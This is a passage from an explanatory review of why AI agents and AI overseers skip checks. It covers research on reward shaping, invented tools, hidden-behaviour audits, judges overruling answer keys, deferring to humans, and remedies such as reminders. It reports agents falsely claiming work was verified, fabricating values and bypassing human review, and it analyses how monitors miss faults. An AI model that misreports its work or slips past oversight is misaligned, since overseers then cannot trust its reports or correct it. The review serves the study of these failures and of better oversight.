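Gemini 3 called the tool almost equally often on both kinds of problem, although the tool helped greatly with one kind and hurt performance on the other. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to a second cause, a "knowledge epistemic illusion" in which models overestimate or underestimate what they know. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 also often made no calls on problems they could almost never solve without the tool. Zeng and colleagues think the models falsely believed they had already found the answer.

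Zeng and colleagues tried to correct the illusion by training models to prefer right answers that took few tool calls over right answers that took many. ReTool-32B then made 83% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 3 points. But this training directly rewarded making fewer calls, so the models may have learned to do that without learning anything about their own limits.

### How the same reward can produce too few calls

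A reward for right answers can also teach an agent to skip checks, if checking makes failure more likely in some other way. Suppose the agent's prior is right 95% of the time, a check always finds the truth, and each training episode has a time limit. If checking makes the agent run out of time in 6% of episodes, it succeeds 94% of the time with the check and 95% without it. Skipping the check then gets more reward on average, even though the reward includes no explicit penalty for checking.

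When the prior is usually right, training also provides little evidence for checking. One common method has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose the shop's agent makes eight attempts at a deletion, four with the query and four without, each on a server where the name is accurate 95% of the time. All eight succeed in 0.95⁴, or 81%, of such groups, and the agent learns nothing about the query's value from them. If none of the eight attempts includes the query, the agent can't learn its value even when every attempt fails. And if names were always accurate in the training environment, the query would never improve the score.

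Penalizing calls gives a model more reason to skip them. In Zeng and colleagues' second reward, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each call reduces the reward for a right answer by 0.05. If one call would guarantee a right answer, calling earns 0.95 and answering at once earns an average of 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that the model is already right. The model should therefore skip the call when it is more than 97.5% sure. That threshold is sensible for a math problem but too low for deleting the shop's database.

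These are predictions based on the form of the reward. Zeng and colleagues studied only math problems with a code tool, and they didn't vary how often the prior was right. If agents trained where their priors are usually wrong skipped as many checks as agents trained where their priors are usually right, that would be evidence against the explanation.

### Reasoning training and invented tools

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve how models reason before they act. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that this training can make a model more likely to invent a tool it doesn't have. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model passed if it said it couldn't do what the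 user asked, and failed if it made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

Researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, with the same data and reward, but required only one to write out its reasoning before acting.

| Version | Failures with no tools | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
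| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training on math problems that involved no tools also raised the failure rates, so the model wasn't just repeating a habit of calling tools. Its score on a standard instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, so it hadn't become much worse at following instructions either. Turning on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3-8B raised failures from 36.2% to 56.8% when the model had an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when it had no tools.

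Yin and colleagues conclude that the invented tools are associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. But the version that reasoned also learned its task much better, so its extra failures may reflect how much training had changed the model. Comparing two versions with equal task scores would help separate these explanations.

The models in this experiment had no tools for checking, so they didn't skip an available check. On a separate test of using available tools, the trained model's score rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Reasoning training may therefore better explain why models falsely report checks than why they skip them. A model that has learned to complete a sequence of reasoning, tool call and result may make up the result when it has no tool to return one.

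The habit was hard to remove. When the model had no tools, explicitly telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered its failure rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest refusal lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered the task score from 0.45 to 0.34.

### When the product decides whether to search

In a chat product, the company's software may influence whether a search happens. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Wired attributed the error to the model's training data, which ended in September 2024.

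The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. Two days after the attack, it put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly (*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?*, CJR, 2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concludes that ChatGPT had failed to search the first time. That is plausible, but far more news coverage was available by the time of the retest, and a single retest can't show how much ChatGPT's behavior varies between attempts.

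Searching uses computing power and makes the user wait, so companies rely on automated systems to decide which questions warrant a search. According to CJR, they don't disclose how these systems work. The AI search company Perplexity, whose product also denied the capture, told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing to it. If that is right, training the model to be better calibrated might not have helped, because that system had already limited what the model could do. Comparing the product with the same model in a plain scaffold would test this explanation. If the model skips as many searches there, the product's routing isn't the cause.

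Users and developers can often choose how much effort a model spends on a question. More effort allows more checks but doesn't guarantee them, and it may make the model more likely to answer from memory. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. This result covers only one model on a test without tools, but it is a reason not to assume that agents verify more when they think longer.

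Wu and colleagues found that most models searched less when the prompt stated a higher price for a search, so at least some skipping depends on price. Time limits could have a similar effect. An agent that skips a slow check shortly before a deadline may be choosing correctly. But the deadline doesn't explain why an agent skips a one-second query if it does so both with a minute left and with a day left.

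### What would count as a deliberate shortcut?

An agent cuts a corner on purpose only if it recognizes that a check is needed and skips it anyway to save effort. A missing tool call and a wrong answer aren't enough to show this. Training could also have reinforced a habit of not checking because checks rarely helped, and that habit would look the same from outside even though the agent never weighed whether to check.

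The revenue workflow that Claude falsely called "verified end-to-end" is a closer case. Claude's instructions required it to run the workflow, so it can't simply have been unaware of the requirement. But it may have lost track of that step or treated its other checks as sufficient. It would be much stronger evidence of a deliberate shortcut if Claude's reasoning before the report showed that it noticed the run was still missing and decided to claim it anyway. The absence of such reasoning wouldn't rule out a deliberate shortcut.

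Changing the agent's situation can provide evidence that doesn't depend on its explanations. Suppose the shop's developers tell the agent that one in twenty databases with "test" in the name is live. If it then starts running the query to check, it had probably been overconfident. If it starts only after they make a slow query fast, the effort had probably deterred it. If it can state that the name might be misleading, that the query takes under a second and that a mistake would destroy the shop's orders, but still deletes the database without checking, neither ignorance nor effort explains its behavior well. More likely, the model is failing to act on what it knows.

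## What happens to oversight when the AI overseer does not check?

Developers often use one model to catch another's mistakes, but the second model can skip a check for the same reasons as the first. Suppose the online shop adds a reviewing agent that has to approve every deletion. The first agent reports that `orders_test` is the test database. The reviewer could run the settings query to check this, or it could approve the deletion without checking because the name makes the report seem plausible.

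An AI overseer is a model that judges, audits or monitors another model. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers use AI overseers because human graders are slow, expensive and often disagree, while simple automatic rules handle open-ended answers badly. A model can follow written criteria and grade large numbers of answers quickly. Developers use its verdicts to compare models, select training data and reward models during training, so a bad verdict can do lasting harm. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a judge accepts an agent's false reports of success, training on its verdicts can teach the agent to make more false reports.

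Some overseers see only what the developer gives them, such as a transcript and a list of criteria, while others can open files, run code or question the model they are auditing. Developers usually assume that an overseer will consult the evidence it has, so they expect a judge to grade by the answer key it is given and an auditor to call the tools it is given.

### What an overseer catches if it checks a third of the time

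Suppose an overseer catches 90% of faults when it checks the evidence and 20% when it relies on its impression of the work. If it checks a third of the time, at random, it catches

1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 20% ≈ 43%.

A developer who had tested this overseer only on tasks that forced it to check would expect 90%. Making its checks perfect would raise the 43% by about 3 points, while getting the overseer to check half the time would raise the figure by about 12 points.

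But an overseer will probably check when something seems wrong rather than at random. Suppose that 100 of 300 faults look odd and the other 200 look fine. From impressions alone, the overseer catches half of the odd-looking faults and 5% of the others, which is still 20% overall. The table shows what it catches if it checks 100 of the 300.

| Which faulty work it checks | Odd-looking faults caught | Plausible faults caught | Total caught |
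|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 60 (20%) |
| A random third | 63 | 67 | 130 (43%) |
| Only the odd-looking work | 90 | 10 | 100 (33%) |

The overseer that checks only when in doubt catches fewer faults because it checks the ones it had a fair chance of noticing anyway. It misses 190 of the 200 plausible faults.

Doubt still helps the overseer decide where to look first. If those 300 faults are spread over 10,000 pieces of work, checking a random third takes about 3,333 checks, while checking everything that looks odd might take 500. But the overseer makes a mistake if it approves the rest just because nothing looked odd.

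Adding a second overseer helps much less if it is suspicious of the same work as the first. Two overseers that each check a random third of the work, with unrelated choices and mistakes, together catch 66% of the faults. Two that both check only the odd-looking work catch about 40%, even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

Oversight is weakest when the overseer shares the worker's priors. The shop's agent deletes a live database because it believes that names like `orders_test` are accurate. A reviewer built on the same model is likely to believe this too, and so to find the deletion plausible. If the reviewer's impressions catch none of these faults, checking a random third of the work catches 30% of them. Checking only when in doubt catches almost none because, as with the value of information, the reviewer sees the least reason to check when it is confident and wrong.

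### Reviewing mistakes that already fooled a model

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding models on faults of this kind. Each model reviewed 1,090 wrong pieces of code and 1,090 correct ones, all written by the same ten models. An agent had submitted each wrong piece as finished, so the reviewers saw only mistakes that had already got past a model.

The reviewers were right 53% of the time on average. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 caught 5% to 23% of the wrong code, which is close to the 20% assumed above for an overseer that relies on impressions. The three GPT models caught more, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. When the reviewers saw a correct and an incorrect version of the same work by the same author, they got both right in only 4% to 19% of cases.

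These figures measure verdicts, so they don't distinguish reviewers that skipped a check from reviewers that ran an inadequate one. The models included some of the strongest available in autumn 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem isn't limited to weak overseers. The missed mistakes also affected later work: an agent failed about twice as often when its next task built on code with an unnoticed fault.

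### An auditor that left its tools unused

An auditor has a harder job than a reviewer because nobody tells it what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors and measured how often an AI auditor found them. There were 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers taught each behavior in two ways and followed each with two kinds of further training to stop the models from admitting to it, which gave four models for each behavior.

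The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another model judged whether any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Extra tool | Hidden behavior found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain prompting tools, including text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
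| Text completion with scaffolding | 58.0% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model under investigation continues raw text without the usual chat format. The model may then write things it wouldn't say as an assistant. In the scaffolded version, a helper model writes many varied openings, runs them all and returns the results to the auditor.

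The plain and scaffolded versions give access to the same technique, but only the scaffolded one helped, partly because the auditor never called the plain version in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Overseers can evidently fail to use a useful source of evidence even when their whole task is to find it.

Skipping the tool can't explain the entire difference, though. If the runs without a call succeeded at the default rate of 35.5%, the runs with a call must have succeeded only about 33% of the time to bring the overall rate to about 35%. The auditor may have used the tool mainly in hard cases, which would make this comparison unfair to the tool. But the researchers also found that auditors used such tools badly. For example, when auditors could force a model to begin its reply with certain words, they often chose words it would probably have written anyway. A rule requiring one call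 to each tool might therefore achieve little, because it wouldn't provide the many good inputs that the scaffolding supplied.

Sheshadri and colleagues give two other explanations for why useful tools don't always produce better audits. One is that noisy tools can distract an auditor. When the auditor had summaries of earlier conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of these runs it used the questions to test ideas from the summaries. It found the model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 with no extra tool. Steering models toward honesty worked even less well, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

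The summaries helped with other behaviors. For the model that defers to users' mistakes, the auditor succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without. But it relied on them too much and explored less on its own.

The other explanation is that forming the right hypothesis is harder than confirming it. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features. For the model that fakes programming solutions, it returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries directly described a model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the auditor mistook it for sycophancy.

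Results also varied widely between the audited models behind the 58.0% figure. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. But no tool added more than 2.1 points on models that had learned it from example conversations and had received the more effective training against confessing. The main results come from one auditor and one underlying model, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that better auditors may need less scaffolding.

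### Judges that overrule the answer key

A judge that is given the question, an answer key and a candidate's answer can decide whether the answer matches the key without searching for anything else. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 models would do this when the key contradicted their priors.

They replaced the correct answer in each key with a wrong one and wrote candidate answers to match both the original and the altered key. A judge that follows the key should accept an answer that matches it and reject one that doesn't, whether or not the key is correct. In one condition, the replacement was a random answer of the same type, so a question about the best goalkeeper might have a key naming someone who never played football. In another, it was a plausible mistake, such as a different goalkeeper. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set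 of science questions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Correct key → random wrong key | Correct key → plausible wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% → 35.1% | 84.7% → 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

Most of the errors came from judges rejecting answers that matched the altered key, seemingly because of their own beliefs. The drop in accuracy nearly disappeared when Lee and colleagues altered the key to match what a judge already believed. It was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model has less reason to be confident about.

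It can be reasonable to doubt an absurd answer key, and a human grader would probably report one. But these judges had instructions to grade against the key, and a developer can't tell from a verdict of "incorrect" that the judge has rejected the key itself. This matters when the key is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, because the judge may then penalize the better answer.

Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ with random keys from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Larger models within a family weren't reliably better, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. So the fault isn't inevitable, and a developer can easily test for it by altering a few keys.

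### Seeing both sides and choosing one

Judges can also discard half of the evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models factual claims and evidence that human fact-checkers had collected. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. The fact-checkers had labeled 150 of the claims "conflicting".

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models voted "refuted", with an average confidence of 96%.

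The panel picked a side on 18.7% of the conflicting claims. Four newer models, each judging alone, did so more often: Mistral Small 4 on 21.3%, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30.0% and GPT-OSS-120B on 48.0%. The prompt told them not to reduce conflicting evidence to one side and included three examples. When Xu used a prompt that only listed the four possible answers, the newer models picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

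Gathering more evidence wouldn't correct these verdicts, because the models had already been given evidence for both sides. Xu therefore asked each model separately, in a new conversation, whether the evidence contained important support and important refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Both had to quote a passage for each side. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, Terra reported a conflict in only 8% of cases and Sonnet in 12%. The other two models did too poorly on control cases for their answers to be informative.

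This resembles the knowing-doing gap in tool use. But the new question pointed the model to the conflict, which it may not have noticed while reaching its original verdict. Xu also had models list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra then picked a side on a conflicting claim, it had listed opposing evidence. Some of those verdicts may be defensible, since a judge can reasonably set aside a weak objection it has listed. The error rates also depend on the fact-checkers' labels, and nobody has independently confirmed the "conflicting" ones.

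Xu's results also bear on rechecking uncertain verdicts and adding more judges, the two remedies a developer might try first. The panel's confidence averaged 90% on its errors and 93% on its correct verdicts, so rechecking only the low-confidence verdicts would miss most of the errors. The panel was unanimous in 14 of the 27 errors for which all three votes were available. In the other 13, one judge declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it. Letting a single vote for "conflicting" decide would have cut the error rate from 18.7% to 10.0%, but lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

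### Does it help to make overseers gather evidence?

An overseer that reads only a transcript can miss faults however carefully it reads. For example, a recording may show an agent editing a document but not whether the file was saved. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents an overseer that inspects the computer after the agent has finished. It first looks around, then lists what the task required and checks each requirement by reading files, databases or the screen. It treats the agent's statement that the task is complete as a claim to test, and it abstains if the evidence is inconclusive.

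They compared it with a judge that assessed the supplied observations in a single pass. The tasks ran on an Android phone (AndroidWorld), an ordinary computer (OSWorld) and a computer with scientific software (ScienceBoard).

| Tasks | Failed work accepted, judge → VeriCUA | Successful work accepted, judge → VeriCUA | VeriCUA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% → 7.7% | 69.7% → 87.9% | 18% |
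| OSWorld | 27.9% → 13.9% | 75.0% → 71.3% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% → 5.4% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 30% |

The evidence-gathering overseer accepted at most half as much failed work as the other overseer. Some of the improvement comes from abstaining, because an abstention counts as a rejection. But an overseer that had only become stricter would also have rejected much more successful work, and VeriCUA rejected only slightly more, on OSWorld. Both overseers and the agents doing the tasks used Gemini 3 Flash, so looking at the results helped even though the overseer presumably shared the agents' priors.

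But access to evidence isn't enough. Sanayei and colleagues compared five overseers, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 long tasks done by a personal assistant, such as auditing a user's subscriptions. People had judged whether the assistant met each of 2,586 criteria. The F1 score in the table combines the share of unmet criteria that an overseer found with the share of its reports that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

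| Overseer | Can inspect the final state | Can inspect the agent's actions | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Yes | Yes | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Yes | No | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.52 | $235 |

Autorubric, which read only the assistant's response, did much worse than three of the overseers that could look beyond the response. But the last overseer did worst of all, even though it had access to everything. Its developers designed it for programming tasks, which may partly explain the result.

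Sauron, which Sanayei and colleagues built, requires its investigator model to cite a source for each claim. Sauron automatically compares exact values with that source and uses a separate model call to check claims that need interpretation. It accepts the investigator's verdict only if the confirmed claims support it. In one task, the assistant being overseen had recorded a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases, while the account data it had retrieved gave $1,832.48. An overseer could find this error only by reading both numbers.

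In a second test, the researchers planted 637 faults and compared each faulty run with a clean one. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Two of the other overseers still did worse when they received the full record of the agent's actions. These results come from Sauron's developers, who used tasks from their company's collection, so independent tests would be valuable.

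In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied whether organizing the evidence helps the overseer. Their software groups related pieces of code or related steps in a session and links them to their sources. They tested eight models with and without it. In one task, the models had to find and explain changes to a program's behavior that its existing tests did not catch. For example, the researchers made a program accept similar answers where the documentation required exact matches.

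The organized evidence improved most scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for understanding the changes stayed at 0.60. Finding evidence and understanding it are evidently separate steps, as they were for the auditors in *AuditBench*. Longer sessions were also harder. When three of the models had the original record of real programming sessions, they cited a relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest cases and 42% of the longest.

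Overseers that gather evidence don't do better on every kind of task. You et al. compared five of them with three ordinary reasoning judges on benchmarks that ask which of two responses is better. On one benchmark, JudgeBench, the best ordinary judge scored 67.7% and the best evidence-gathering judge 66.7%, and most of the other evidence-gathering judges scored lower. This isn't surprising, because the two responses often contain most of what a judge needs. Gathering evidence matters more when the answer is in a file or database that the judge hasn't been given.

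Checking can also introduce errors. You et al. note that an overseer can check the wrong claim or misread a result, and its verdict may then look better supported than it is. An overseer also needs a way to report that it couldn't complete a check. In the system that *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes, a failed or unavailable check appears as "not verified", and ordinary software computes the verdict, so no model can award a pass directly.

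### Deferring to a person

The final overseer is often a person, but an agent may have to decide whether to involve one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) analyze this choice in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to allow it. The person knows how good the action would be for her, while the robot shares her goals but is unsure how well the action would serve them.

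Let *U* be the action's value to the person, with 0 for being switched off. If the robot defers, she allows the action only when *U* is positive. The robot's expected gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The gain is never negative, for the same reason that free evidence never hurts on average. Deferring amounts to checking with someone who knows the answer.

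Suppose the shop's agent wants to delete a folder of old files to free up space. It thinks there is a 90% chance that deleting the folder is worth 10 to the developer and a 10% chance that she needs the files, in which case deleting it is worth −50.

- Deleting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.
- Asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Asking gains 5, all of it from the cases in which she says no. Now suppose the agent estimates only a 0.1% chance that she needs the files. Deleting then seems to be worth 9.94 and asking 9.99, so asking seems to gain only about 0.05. If interrupting her lowers the value by even 1, asking seems pointless. But if the real chance is still 10%, asking would have gained 4 even after that reduction, and the agent has bypassed the one person who could have corrected it, despite following the model correctly.

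An agent that learns from each answer will ask less over time. That is desirable if it has learned the right lesson, but if it hasn't, it stops asking before anyone can correct it. This is a serious objection to relying on uncertainty to keep agents deferential.

The basic model also assumes that the developer always decides correctly. Suppose she errs with probability *e*, whether or not she needs the files. For the agent that assigns the bad case a 10% probability, asking is worth 9 − 14*e*, which beats acting as long as she errs less than about 36% of the time. The agent that assigns it 0.1% should defer only if she errs less than about once in 200 decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize this trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. An overconfident agent could conclude that it serves the developer best by ignoring her.

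The overseer may also skip the check herself. If she looks in the folder a third of the time and otherwise approves whatever the agent proposes, deferring to her gains 5/3 instead of 5. If she approves every request because the agent's description sounds plausible, deferring gains nothing. Asking a person for permission helps only if she knows something the agent doesn't or is willing to find out.

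A more basic objection is that the robot in the game already wants what the person wants. An agent with a different goal would have no such reason to let her stop it, however unsure it was about her preferences. The game shows why a well-intentioned but uncertain agent would defer, but not how to train one, and current language models may not weigh expected values when they decide whether to ask. An agent could also be willing to defer and still not know what to ask, like the agents in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, which missed most of the important facts.

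## What makes agents check when they should?

To get their agent to run the settings query before it deletes `orders_test`, the online shop's developers can put a reminder in the conversation, have the agent calculate whether the query is worth running, or show it an outside estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. They can also make the scaffold block the deletion until the query has run, or retrain the model. Blocking the deletion works even if the agent would ignore a reminder, but someone has to decide which evidence the scaffold should require.

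### Reminders

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents software to repair, then blocked the work in a way that only outside help could fix, for instance by making the source code read-only. Across eight models, the agents had gathered enough evidence to recognize that they needed help in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. Instead of acting on it, they made about 39 more tool calls, and in a third of runs they used up all 80 permitted steps.

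A tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, cut the average number of extra calls from 39 to 17.5. The share of runs that used all 80 steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. But some agents then gave up too soon. In 10 of the 816 runs where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, the agent handed over the task without doing any work.

One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the new tool, so Chen and colleagues tried reminders. A simple program checked for patterns such as a denied edit, a file that belongs to the administrator, and a refused attempt to change its permissions. The program listed these for the model, prompted the model to consider what it could still do, and provided a partly completed form for requesting help. If the model asked for help, a script removed the obstacle and the model continued. The table compares 510 runs with reminders and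 510 without.

| | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent asked for help | 83 | 217 |
| Tasks solved by the end | 39 | 111 |
| Unsupported claims of verification before any help | 13 | 5 |
| Unsupported claims of verification over the whole run | 22 | 32 |
| Average steps before any help | 26.0 | 22.3 |
| Average steps over the whole run | 30.4 | 32.1 |

The reminders led to more requests for help. For the four obstacles that could trigger a reminder, requests rose from 21 to 158 in 408 runs. For the fifth, which never triggered a reminder, requests went from 62 to 59 in 102 runs. Overall, agents with reminders solved 72 more tasks, but they took about 6% more steps and made 134 more requests for help.

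There is no good evidence that the reminders made the agents more honest about verification. The early drop from 13 unsupported claims to 5 is weak evidence because Chen and colleagues ran many comparisons and didn't adjust this result for them. The later rise from 22 to 32 could easily be chance. The counts also rely on a single AI assistant's judgment of which claims were unsupported, and that assistant had access to the overall results.

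The reminders got more agents to the point where they could claim success, but the agents seem to have been no more careful once they got there, which may be why the early gain disappeared. After receiving help, 9 of 83 agents without reminders (11%) went on to make an unsupported claim, compared with 27 of 217 agents with them (12%). The similar rates aren't surprising, since the reminders were about obstacles and not about testing the finished work.

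Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested a more general reminder. They gave four models 30 tasks and made a tool fail in each, for example by denying access to a file or returning only some of the rows in a table. They then added a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. The share of runs that ended in a fabricated answer, meaning a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact, fell from 17.3% to 13.7%. The instruction helped only when agents could see that something was wrong. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the tool denied access, but went from 38% to 40% when it silently returned incomplete data.

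### Calculating the value of a question

An agent can also estimate the value of information before it decides whether to ask its user something. Dong and colleagues proposed one method for this, and Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, proposed another. Both take roughly these steps:

1. The model lists hypotheses about what the user wants and gives each a probability or weight.
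2. It proposes several questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the answers the user might give and revises its probabilities after each one.
4. From these simulated answers, it estimates each question's value of information.
5. It subtracts the cost of the question. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it. Otherwise, the agent acts.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings of these rules and kept the best, which favored the rules because a developer wouldn't know the best setting in advance. Their method still matched or beat the best rule in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash in a guessing game where naming the right disease earned ten times as much as naming the right animal.

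| Cost per question | Score with the calculation | Best score with a simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asking nothing) |

When asking cost 0.20, the agent would have done better if it had never asked. It probably overestimated how much its questions would help, because an agent that estimated this accurately shouldn't lose by asking, on average.

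Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their agent on cooking tasks for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. When the agent could learn from examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked did about six points worse than their agent.

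In a separate test with ambiguous questions, the agent appropriately asked fewer clarifying questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. More thinking without the calculation did not produce this benefit. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to write its answer.

The calculation itself takes work. With five hypotheses and five candidate questions, as in the test with ambiguous questions, an agent might evaluate 25 simulated answers before it asks anything. This may be worthwhile before interrupting a person, but it makes little sense before a settings query that takes under a second.

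A more serious problem is that the same model supplies the hypotheses, the probabilities and the simulated answers. Suppose the shop's agent generates five independent guesses about what `orders_test` contains, and each has a 5% chance of being "live orders", which is the true rate. There is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of the five is "live orders". In that case, every simulated query returns "test", the calculated value of the query is zero, and the agent deletes the database without checking, even though the model is well calibrated.

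Asking for five *different* explanations would help, because "live orders" would then probably be among them. If a mistake means a loss of 1,000 and a query means a loss of 1, the agent would run the query as long as it gave that explanation a probability above 0.1%. So the calculation can help an agent that hasn't considered how it might be wrong, but not one that considers the possibility and gives it almost no probability. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals, although mistakes about diseases mattered more.

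### Showing the agent outside scores

An agent that can't judge its own answers might do better if another model also assesses them. *CALVERT* (Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) gives a question-answering agent four scores before it chooses each step. Two measure the model's confidence by how strongly it affirms that its answer is correct and how consistently it gives that answer over repeated attempts. The other two are the average and lowest ratings from a separate, smaller verifier model, which splits the answer into claims and rates how well the retrieved documents support each one.

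The agent can ignore the scores. It can give its answer, search again, rewrite the answer using the documents it has, or split the question into smaller ones. The next table shows how the scores changed the results of two models on four sets of 300 questions. F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

| Questions | Mistral-24B, F1 | Mistral-24B, change in steps | Qwen3-32B, F1 | Qwen3-32B, change in steps |
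|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step) | 67.9 → 65.2 | −2.61 | 71.1 → 72.5 | −1.26 |
| 2Wiki (multi-step) | 68.0 → 70.8 | −0.60 | 66.0 → 69.7 | −1.87 |
| MuSiQue (multi-step) | 32.7 → 34.7 | +0.23 | 42.6 → 42.4 | −0.64 |
| WiTQA (single facts) | 87.5 → 89.2 | +0.30 | 82.2 → 86.9 | +0.25 |

The agents mostly took fewer steps on the multi-step questions and searched more on the single-fact questions, where they had relied too much on memory. The same scores could therefore reduce both checking too much and checking too little, which a blanket instruction to verify can't do. The main exception is Mistral on HotpotQA, where it saved more steps than anywhere else but lost 2.7 points, so it may have stopped too early. Some of the smaller differences could be chance. The step counts also omit the work of producing the scores, which includes repeated attempts at an answer and a new verifier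 rating every turn.

A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, seems to have needed training before it could benefit from the scores. Before training, it did worse with them than without them. Vinod and colleagues trained it with a reward for good answers and a penalty for extra steps and costly actions. Its F1 on HotpotQA rose to 45.6 with the scores, compared with 39.7 after the same training without them and 38.6 before any training.

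The verifier measures how well the evidence supports a claim. If every search result repeats the same false answer, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments with corrupted tools, that answer would score well. But the verifier can catch a claim that goes beyond the evidence, however sure the agent is. For example, it should give "this is the test database" a low rating if the only evidence is a list of database names.

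### Checking the final answer

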